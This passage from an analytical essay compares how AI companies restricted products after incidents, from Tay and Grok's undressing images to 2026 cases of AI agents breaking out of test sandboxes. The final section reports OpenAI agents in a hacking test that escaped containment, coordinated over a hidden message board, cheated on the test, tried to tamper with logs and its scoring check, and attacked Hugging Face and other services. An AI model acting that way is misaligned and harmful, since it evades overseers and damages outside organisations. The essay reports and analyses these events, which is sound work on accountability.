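The fall from 77 to 74 per cent amounts to about six replies and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is larger and came mostly from a few topics. For depression, the share dropped from 63 per cent to 3, while for suicide and self-harm it dropped from 88 to 77. Other things improved. Replies were about half as long, the reviewers judged much of their content clinically sound, and ChatGPT refused to help a teenager hide an eating disorder from her mother. It refused sexual role-play both before and after the launch.

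The study can't show that the teenage version caused these changes, because OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between the two rounds. According to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning*, OpenAI says its own data show under-18s seeing more hotline information over the period. That could be true of all conversations even if it isn't true of these 201 prompts, but outsiders can't check the data. Common Sense Media also has a stake in the results, because it sponsored the California law on chatbots and children that ChatGPT failed to satisfy in its tests, although the institute that ran the tests also receives money from the OpenAI Foundation.

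To test OpenAI's age prediction, testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, about puberty, locker combinations and middle school homework. In some prompts, they said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the teenage version. OpenAI replied that it needs further checks before it decides someone's age and that it applies some protections in the meantime. Waiting for more evidence avoids restricting adults by mistake, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it would choose the under-18 version when unsure.

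Several of the weakest protections were those that would have reduced use. A teenager could get past parent-set study hours by deleting one word from a message, and past a block on night-time use by changing the device's time zone. The testers sent nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch and saw two reminders to take a break. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, ChatGPT asked the user to rate the app on the App Store. These could all be oversights in a hurried launch, but a company that wanted to keep its users talking would have little reason to fix them quickly.

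OpenAI could probably afford firmer limits. Teenagers use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2 per cent of them used it for more than three hours in a row, according to OpenAI figures reported in CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. A three-hour cap would cost the company very little and would mainly affect the heaviest users, who may include those most like Adam Raine.

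On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced further limits, mostly on violence. ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even when a question seems harmless. It will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, and it can end a conversation with someone who seems fixated on violence. After several such conversations, OpenAI may pause the account, and it plans to tell parents if the account belongs to a teenager. OpenAI also says it has strengthened age prediction. None of these changes directly fixes the missing alerts about suicide and eating disorders that Common Sense Media had reported three weeks earlier. The focus on violence is consistent with a response to the dozens of lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge, though OpenAI may have started the work long before Common Sense Media published its test results.

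Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI will publish its first report on community safety in early 2027 and update it every six months. Regular figures would make it easier to see whether the stricter limits for teens last.

### Lawsuits and rules that also bind rivals

Most of the lawsuits over chatbots haven't produced a judgment. Character.AI and Google, which had hired the start-up's founders, agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families on undisclosed terms. Such a settlement compensates the families, but the public doesn't see the internal documents that a trial might have revealed.

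OpenAI has fought the Tumbler Ridge cases. Seven families had already sued when 30 teachers and students who were at the school filed their own lawsuits in September 2026 (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). Eby blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation, which he called inexcusable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). Later that month, OpenAI asked a U.S. court to dismiss the cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

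OpenAI has also resisted disclosure. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked for documents in February 2026 and ordered OpenAI to produce them in September, but OpenAI challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). In December a federal judge in California rejected OpenAI's request to keep the killer's conversations sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing advice on making weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse ChatGPT of responding to requests for violent sexual fantasies from a user who had said she was a minor. A company defending lawsuits has an obvious reason to keep such records private, but customers can't punish failures they can't see, which weakens the case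 for the market view.

Adam's Law, a new California law named after Adam Raine, should reduce the dependence on lawsuits. It covers crisis referrals, alerts to parents and age checks, and takes effect in July 2027. OpenAI endorsed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). A company that has already paid to build these protections gains if its rivals must build them too.

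Chatbot companies face a conflict between children's safety and the time children spend on a product, and a social media settlement shows how much that conflict can matter to a company. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay American states up to $17 billion over ten years to end claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Subject to the judge's approval, Meta also accepted a default limit of two hours a day for minors, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and an independent auditor. At trial the states pointed to Instagram's "Take a Break" feature, which Meta had promoted publicly but only 1.8 per cent of teenagers used, according to The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*. OpenAI's break reminders could prove just as marginal.

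The full payment averages $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue, so the limits on use may matter more to Meta than the money. Meta owes about $5.3 billion of the total only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar measures and together pay a matching sum, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The default limit for minors will also fall from two hours to one if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta was thus willing to pay more and accept a stricter limit, provided teenagers couldn't move to a rival without one.

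## Image tools and offensive chatbot output

People who want a sexualised image of someone they know can also move to whichever company allows it. In January 2026, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused to sexualise people's photographs, while Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, usually agreed. xAI took about two weeks to stop Grok's public account from undressing people in photographs, and it left the function available elsewhere. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had each reacted within days to their own scandals over offensive output. xAI had also reacted within days when Grok praised Hitler in July 2025.

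### Tay and Bing

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. The company apologised and said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test on 30 March and shut it down again. Tay was an experiment with no paying users, so Microsoft lost almost nothing by withdrawing it.

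Microsoft had more to lose with the new Bing, a search engine with a built-in chatbot, which it hoped would win users from Google. It opened Bing to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. In long conversations, the chatbot insulted some of them, and it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. On 17 February, the day after Roose's article appeared, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, each a question and a reply (OnMSFT, *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session*, 2023).

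Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long conversations could confuse the model. It added that the vast majority of testers found their answer within five turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The limit therefore had little effect on most testers, but many asked for longer chats, and Microsoft started raising the limit four days later.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
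|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

The later figures come from Digital Trends, Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session*, Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

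Microsoft thus raised the limit sixfold in 15 weeks, but it had added another safeguard in the meantime. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*, Bing now ended the conversation when a user asked it anything personal, even "How are you?" A crude limit that a company can impose overnight may be a sensible way to gain time for a more precise one. Microsoft said engineering progress had given it the confidence to allow longer chats. Users had also demanded them, and outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed to the decision.

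### Gemini's images of people

Google added images of people to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. Users soon found that it drew Black and Asian soldiers when asked for German troops from 1943, and often refused to draw white people. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave two causes, both guardrails that went too far. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people but hadn't excluded requests for which a range made no sense, and the model had become much more cautious than Google intended.

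Google admitted the problem on Wednesday 21 February, stopped generating images of people on Thursday and published Raghavan's explanation on Friday, according to Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024). No regulator had ordered the pause. Most of the anger came from American conservatives, including Republicans in the House of Representatives. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* predicted that the subject would eventually come up in a congressional hearing.

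Gizmodo (2024) pointed out that Prabhakar Raghavan, who signed the apology, ran Search and advertising, which bring in most of Google's money. He told readers that Gemini was separate from Search and recommended Search for reliable information about current events. Google evidently didn't want the scandal to spread to Search.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the feature would return within weeks. Google restored it about six months later, on 28 August, starting with paying customers. The rest of Gemini stayed online, so the pause affected only a small part of the product.

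Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by about 4.4 per cent on Monday 26 February, cutting its market value by roughly $80 billion, while the American market as a whole fell by about 0.4 per cent. The shares had regained their earlier level by 18 March, helped by reports that Apple might put Gemini on the iPhone. The fall can't have caused the pause, which came four days earlier. It may also have reflected a broader worry that Google was falling behind in AI, with Gemini's images of soldiers only the latest evidence.

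### Sora 2

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. Users immediately filled the app with famous cartoon characters, because OpenAI had left it to copyright owners to object to their use. On 3 October Sam Altman said that OpenAI would give owners more control, moving closer to asking their permission first, and would try to share revenue with them. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios, publicly demanded action on 6 October.

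OpenAI's rules required consent for videos of living people but not of the dead. On 16 October OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request, after users had made disrespectful ones, and it let representatives of recently deceased public figures ask for the same. On 20 October it promised stronger protection for living performers in a joint statement with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the actor Bryan Cranston, whose likeness had appeared without his consent.

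Copyrighted characters had helped make OpenAI's app popular, and the people who objected weren't its users, so the company had commercial reasons to ignore them. But American law lets a copyright owner claim up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, and a large studio owns thousands of works. OpenAI also wanted to do business with the studios, and it could see without a court order that they could hurt it.

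### Grok's antisemitic posts

xAI's chatbot Grok has its own app and a public account on X (formerly Twitter), which xAI also owns. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring.

Less than two months later, xAI itself told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok's account praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". That evening xAI started deleting posts, temporarily stopped the account from replying in text and removed the instruction. On 12 July it apologised, saying an update had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users for 16 hours.

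On 9 July a Turkish court blocked some Grok posts that had insulted President Erdoğan, and a Polish minister said he would report xAI to the European Commission. xAI had already acted by then, so embarrassment is a more likely explanation for its response than government pressure.

xAI's business seems to have suffered little. The company launched a new model, Grok 4, the day after the posts. On 14 July the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, and similar ones with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The department had presumably been negotiating for months, but it could have delayed the announcement.

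### How xAI came to offer undressing

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post report by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, describes the lead-up to the image scandal, based on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees. After Musk left his government job in May 2025, he pressed xAI to make Grok more popular and championed a metric called "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to it. xAI loosened its rules on sexual material and released companion characters that it had instructed to be jealous and possessive. It had told staff to skip sexual images when labelling training data, so that Grok wouldn't learn to make them, but by the summer it had dropped this precaution.

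xAI had plenty of warning. X's safety teams told management repeatedly that the tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities. One person who worked on the image generator estimated that Grok had been complying with about 90 per cent of requests to undress someone since the spring. In June a post on X about Grok undressing women got more than 27 million views. For most of the year, two or three people made up the team responsible for preventing major harms, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. Most of these claims come from anonymous former staff, and xAI didn't answer the reporters' questions, but the Post also obtained some of the documents.

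In August xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, and in December it built its image editor into X. Anyone with an account could then reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply.

### What X restricted, and when

| Date | X and xAI | Regulators and governments |
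|---|---|---|
| 2–5 January 2026 | Grok's account admits "lapses in safeguards" | French ministers complain to prosecutors, and India demands an explanation |
| 5 January | | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, gives X until 9 January to explain itself, and the European Commission calls the images illegal |
| 8–9 January | X limits image generation by Grok's account to paying users | Ofcom's deadline expires |
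| 10–11 January | | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X stops Grok's account from showing real people in revealing clothing, and announces further blocks in some countries | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| 16 January | | California orders xAI to stop making such images |
| 26 January | | The European Commission opens an investigation |
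| 3 February | | French authorities search X's Paris offices |

On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported an admission of "lapses in safeguards". The admission deserves little weight because it appeared on an account whose posts are written by a chatbot, and sexualized images kept appearing for days. According to TechSpot, X's spokesperson put the responsibility on users, who would face the same consequences for creating illegal images as for uploading them. UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images* reports that Musk responded to some early complaints with laughing emojis.

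X made its first real change on 8 January, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), or on 9 January, according to Nolan (2026). The dates may differ only because of time zones. Free users could no longer get images from Grok's account, which greatly reduced the number of images, but subscribers still could. The separate Grok app still made images for people without a subscription, according to *Musk's AI bot Grok limits image generation on X to paid users* (Arab News, 2026).

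The paywall angered critics most. A subscription cost $8 a month, and 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* accused Musk of trying to make money from the abuse. The paywall also had gaps, and everyone on X could still see what subscribers had made. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called it "an insult" that Grok still allowed sexualised images for people willing to pay, according to NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. X argued that payment makes abusers easier to identify, which is a real advantage but doesn't help much if the company lets them carry on.

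X announced its second change on 14 January (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers. For other ways of using Grok, X and xAI promised to block such images only where the law forbids them.

The dates alone can't show why X acted, because regulators, victims, journalists and politicians were all pressing it at once. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) shows that Ofcom's deadline fell on the day the paywall was reported, and X's second step came two days after the formal investigation began. The country-by-country block is better evidence of X's motive, because a company worried about the law has a reason to treat customers in Texas and London differently, while a company worried about losing disgusted customers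 does not.

X was also strictest where regulators had the clearest powers. Ofcom could examine what appeared on X. The standalone Grok service had looser limits, and Ofcom said that British law didn't let it investigate the creation of illegal images by that service. However, Grok's public posts were also the most embarrassing for xAI, so the pattern also fits fear of bad publicity.

### Counting the images

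Three groups estimated how much of Grok's output was sexual. For AI Forensics, a European non-profit, Bouchaud collected 20,000 images posted between 25 December and 1 January and classified them with one of Google's models. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports that 53 per cent of the images showed people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis, and that about four-fifths of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions.

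The New York Times found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images from the later period through two models, one to identify women and one to identify sexual content, and then checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41 per cent of all the images from that period, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

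The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the watchdog group that had also tested ChatGPT's advice to teenagers, took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made from 29 December to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group judged 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, to be sexualised. At that rate, about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made in those 11 days were sexualised. The higher figure is unsurprising, because the group also counted images of men and children and covered two more days.

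Its best-known number, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is extrapolated from 101 images in the sample. Even if the group classified all 101 correctly, sampling error would leave a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes about age could widen that range considerably. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, but the group was estimating sexualised images of people who looked like children, and some of those may not meet the legal definition.

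None of these counts measured consent, and some people had asked Grok to alter their own pictures. But Bouchaud found that 97.5 per cent of users who called on Grok in a reply were replying to somebody else's post. Although that figure includes ordinary questions as well as image requests, it suggests that very few of the people pictured had asked for the images.

### Tests after the restrictions

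The second restriction worked on Grok's public account, at least compared with what came before. Conger and colleagues found that the account largely ignored requests for bikinis afterwards, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The Post found that Americans could still make the banned images in the Grok app.

Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok more systematically, with fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked for sexualised or humiliating versions and often added that the person hadn't consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the results:

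| Test dates | Requests | Grok complied |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 (67%) |

In 17 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok they would use the image to degrade the person. The lower rate in late January could mean xAI had tightened its rules, but a difference this large between such small samples would arise by chance about one time in ten. Some of the first requests may also have come before the new limits had reached every user. Reuters didn't ask for full nudity, so the tests don't show whether Grok would have broken the strictest laws.

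When the reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, all three refused. This counts against the view that competition pushes every company to match the one with the weakest safeguards. xAI's rivals could see Grok rising in the app rankings and kept their safeguards anyway. But offering what the leaders refused was an obvious way for a company far behind them to get noticed.

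### Usage and revenue

Grok became more popular during the scandal. Siddiqui and colleagues, citing figures from the research firm Sensor Tower, report that average daily downloads of its app were 72 per cent higher between 1 and 19 January than in the same part of December. In Apple's ranking of free apps, it rose from dozens of places below ChatGPT to the top ten. On 6 January Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said the site had just had its highest engagement ever.

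Some of this growth had other causes. American forces captured Venezuela's president on 3 January, which would have sent people to X regardless of Grok, and Bier didn't mention the images. Many people may also have downloaded Grok because it was in the news. But the figures show that disgusted users did not leave in large numbers during those weeks.

Neither xAI nor X has published revenue for January 2026, so outsiders don't know how many people subscribed after the paywall was introduced. xAI announced on 6 January that it had raised $20 billion, but its investors had probably decided to invest before the scandal broke. French prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a March report in Le Monde that Vergnolle links to, but this has not been proven.

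The paywall could have made financial sense if it brought in more than X expected to lose in fines. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. If X's revenue were $3 billion a year, the largest fine would be $300 million, and if X put the chance of that fine at 5 per cent, it would expect to lose $15 million. About 156,000 extra subscribers paying $8 a month for a year would cover that. The revenue and the odds are invented, and the calculation leaves out possible fines elsewhere and the risk of losing access to whole countries.

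Regulators have been slow to penalise X. By 14 October 2026 Ofcom had made no finding against the company, even a provisional one, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found one unrelated fault, which under certain conditions let accounts see pornography without proving their age, and X corrected this as soon as Ofcom raised it. In December the European Commission's case was also still open. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports EU law requires from X had mentioned Grok, and that one had called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". A new EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect that week. The US federal government had largely not intervened, according to Branch's *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma* (2026), although 35 state attorneys general had written to xAI.

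### Why the companies reacted differently

xAI had fewer business customers to embarrass than Microsoft and Google, and its most prominent customer wasn't deterred. On 12 January, while governments were blocking Grok, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the Pentagon would bring it onto its networks.

Advertising explains part of the contrast with Google. Many advertisers had left X after Musk bought it in 2022, and he had publicly told them he didn't want their money if they meant to pressure him, so X had less advertising revenue to lose. But Microsoft acted fastest of all over Tay, even though it depends far less on advertising than Google does.

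Musk's views clearly mattered, since he wanted an edgier chatbot and joined in the bikini craze. But they can't be the whole explanation, because he also owned xAI in July 2025, when it took down the antisemitic posts within hours.

Regulators were most active in the case where the company was slowest to act. They had no reason to intervene over Tay or Bing because Microsoft had already acted. Since regulators mostly get involved when a company hasn't corrected itself, their activity in the slowest case doesn't show that they delay corrections.

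The companies' responses depended more on who was harmed and whether the company had wanted the behaviour. Tay, Bing and Gemini mainly embarrassed their makers. The women in Grok's pictures were often not its users, so they could not put pressure on xAI by cancelling a subscription. Nobody at Microsoft wanted Bing to declare its love for a journalist, so removing the fault also improved the product. But xAI had spent months making Grok produce sexual material more readily, so a guardrail removed something that attracted users. The same was true of Replika's erotic role-play.

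Several of the cases don't fit this pattern well. Grok's praise of Hitler harmed Jews who had never used it, but xAI acted the same day. xAI had also deliberately instructed Grok to be politically incorrect, even if the result went further than it wanted. Sora's cartoon characters were popular and the harm fell on outsiders, yet OpenAI gave in within three days. Unlike the women on X, the studios had lawyers, money and a clear legal claim. Outsiders' ability to make a company pay therefore seems to matter more than their being outsiders, as the liability view predicts.

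### Why six famous cases can't give a rate

In all six cases the company eventually restricted something, but these cases don't show that companies nearly always do. Even if the six were a random sample, a true response rate of 61 per cent would produce six responses out of six about one time in 20. The cases also come from only four companies, and two of the cases involved the same owner within six months.

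Famous scandals aren't a random sample of incidents. They become famous partly because a company withdraws a product, which gives journalists a second story to write. Xiao and colleagues counted responses across a whole database and found a design change after only about 11 per cent of incidents.

As with Tesla's repeated crashes, the count depends on where one incident ends and the next begins. If the undressing scandal started with the widely seen post of June 2025, xAI took about seven months to respond rather than two weeks.

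## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

xAI could restrict Grok's image editing without delaying its next model. OpenAI and Anthropic faced a more expensive choice in the summer of 2026, after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Both companies stopped some of their training and testing, which holds up the new models that a developer relies on for revenue, and OpenAI later shelved a model that it had planned to release. No law ordered them to do this, so the events are awkward for anyone who thinks companies never put safety ahead of speed unless someone forces them. However, OpenAI's agents had been getting out of their test environments for nearly eight weeks before the company realised how serious the problem was, and the public learned of several incidents months late.

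### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in mainly to a model the company was training for research and didn't plan to release. OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, which are virtual computers meant to keep an agent away from outside systems and, in most cases, from other agents. In May the agents found ways to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this late that month, but the leaders who later dealt with the problem didn't know how much the agents were communicating.

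On 4 July the agents caused an outage. OpenAI's security staff closed the gaps they knew about, rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests. By 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding, agents were back on the internet.

In ExploitGym, the test that led to the break-in, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents that couldn't solve a task honestly rarely gave up. Between 10 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained limited private data. Fortune (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name.

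Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI staff found the agents after an alert on 19 July and connected them to the attack the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI told the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement.

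OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Two came from METR, a testing organisation, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Greenblatt's summary (2026) says that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says that its scoring program didn't run the check that the agents were trying to get past, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

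The investigation supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did better than its account of what the company did. The researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI, and the company defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July. That leaves out late May, when staff first saw agents on the internet, so outsiders depend mostly on OpenAI to explain why nobody acted on that warning. OpenAI could also redact the report, although the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note a redaction in the text.

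METR has since called for much fuller investigations of such incidents. These would cover whether training had rewarded the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause, according to The Decoder. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, so it suggests a narrower first investigation to give the public the basic facts sooner.

### Six incidents compared

Other developers soon had incidents of their own to report.

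| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When others learned of it | What the company restricted | When the restriction ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 10–13 July 2026 | Warning signs from late May, full link on 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Two-week pause in training models for release, and a hold on its largest planned training run | 28 August for the largest run |
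| OpenAI's agents and the Australian Medicare portal | June | By 10 September | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September | No separate restriction known | Not applicable |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Pause in outside cybersecurity tests and in riskier training | Mostly by 31 August |
| Meta | Unclear | By 5 August | 5 August | Unclear | Unclear |
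| Google | A test in May | Unclear | September, when Google confirmed press reports | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's research model reaches the internet | 20 September | 20 September | By 25 September | Halt to training and testing of its most capable models | 1 October, announced on 23 October |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed their incidents within 16 days in July and August. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted the other two to search their own records. They may also have expected less blame once a rival had gone first. The testing arrangements may have contributed too, since ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* links one outside testing firm to incidents at all three companies.

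### What the companies gave up

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. This type of training rewards a model for completing tasks. Fortune reports that smaller-scale training and tests continued. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, more than five weeks after disclosing the incident. On 3 September, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model.

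The second pause was shorter but broader. On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI then stopped nearly all training and testing of its most capable models, and most internal work in which those models used tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

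The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions. OpenAI gave up more than the companies in the chatbot cases, which restricted a feature and kept selling the rest. But business customers also don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions, and OpenAI could still sell them GPT-6 Astra, so someone who thinks commercial incentives lead to safeguards would expect a company to hold back such a model.

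In response, Anthropic stopped outside firms' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly stopped its own. It also paused training in riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, says most of this training had resumed, but some environments would stay closed until staff had reviewed them by hand or Anthropic had deployed a better filter. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that outside testing had also resumed, although Gizmodo thought Anthropic's post left the restart date open.

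Neither company has said how much money its pause cost. OpenAI wrote in August that securing its research had "incurred great cost and delays" (OpenAI), but it had an interest in making its sacrifice sound large. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old. Two weeks is roughly a thirteenth of that period, so a delay of that length matters but is unlikely to ruin a company. The companies also kept selling existing models during the pauses.

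The pauses also overlapped. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in August, each because of its own incident, so each lost less ground to the other than it would have by pausing alone. Their pauses are therefore weaker evidence of what a developer would do if its closest rival were racing ahead.

### Safeguards that OpenAI already had

OpenAI could probably have prevented the break-in with tools it had already built. It had software that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to suspicious plans, and used it on many training runs but not on the tests in which the agents escaped. OpenAI later ran the current version of this software on records of the incident and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In another later test, the instructions and controls that surround the public ChatGPT made a model over 100 times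 less likely to attack infrastructure.

There was a reason to leave some of those protections off. A cybersecurity test should show what someone could do with a model after removing its safeguards, and it can't do that if the model refuses to attack anything. But software that only monitors the model and alerts staff wouldn't have made the test less informative, though it would have used some computing power and staff time.

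The externality problem explains the gap better than competition for customers does, because OpenAI applied its strongest protections to the products its customers used, while the victims of an escaped test would mostly be other people. Competition for customers doesn't explain the gap well, since OpenAI wouldn't have lost customers by monitoring its own tests. Competition may still have mattered if staff were in a hurry, but OpenAI's published account doesn't show this.

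Even that explanation is incomplete, because OpenAI was also a victim. Between 13 and 19 July its agents gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. A company that cared only about its profits would want to prevent this, and OpenAI had most of the tools to do so. But it underestimated the danger, which is the overconfidence that Askell and colleagues warned about, and the people who saw the early signs didn't get the message to those who could have stopped the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

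Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, blamed the incidents on insufficient security controls and on models that improved faster than the company had expected, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Many security experts put more weight on the controls and think basic precautions could have prevented many of the incidents. If they are right, waiting for an incident before adding safeguards was a poor way to save money.

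OpenAI has since required the monitoring in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its 2026 models, can use tools. When the software raises one of its most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

### Late disclosures

OpenAI told the public within a day of tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to the police, so keeping quiet would have been a serious risk for OpenAI. Its disclosure record is worse for incidents that nobody else had announced.

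In one incident, OpenAI's agents filled a dormant wiki with posts. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said it had historically treated misaligned behaviour as a research question and described it in research publications. It considered the Hugging Face attack different because that had damaged the security of two companies. The distinction is partly reasonable, since strange posts on an abandoned website hurt hardly anyone. But the agents' escape from their test environments had also seemed like a technical curiosity until the agents reached Hugging Face.

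OpenAI said that neither it nor other AI developers had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15 days. These reports go to officials, not the public, and the wiki posts don't fit any of the categories neatly. OpenAI was therefore right that there was a gap in reporting standards, but the gap was narrower than it suggested.

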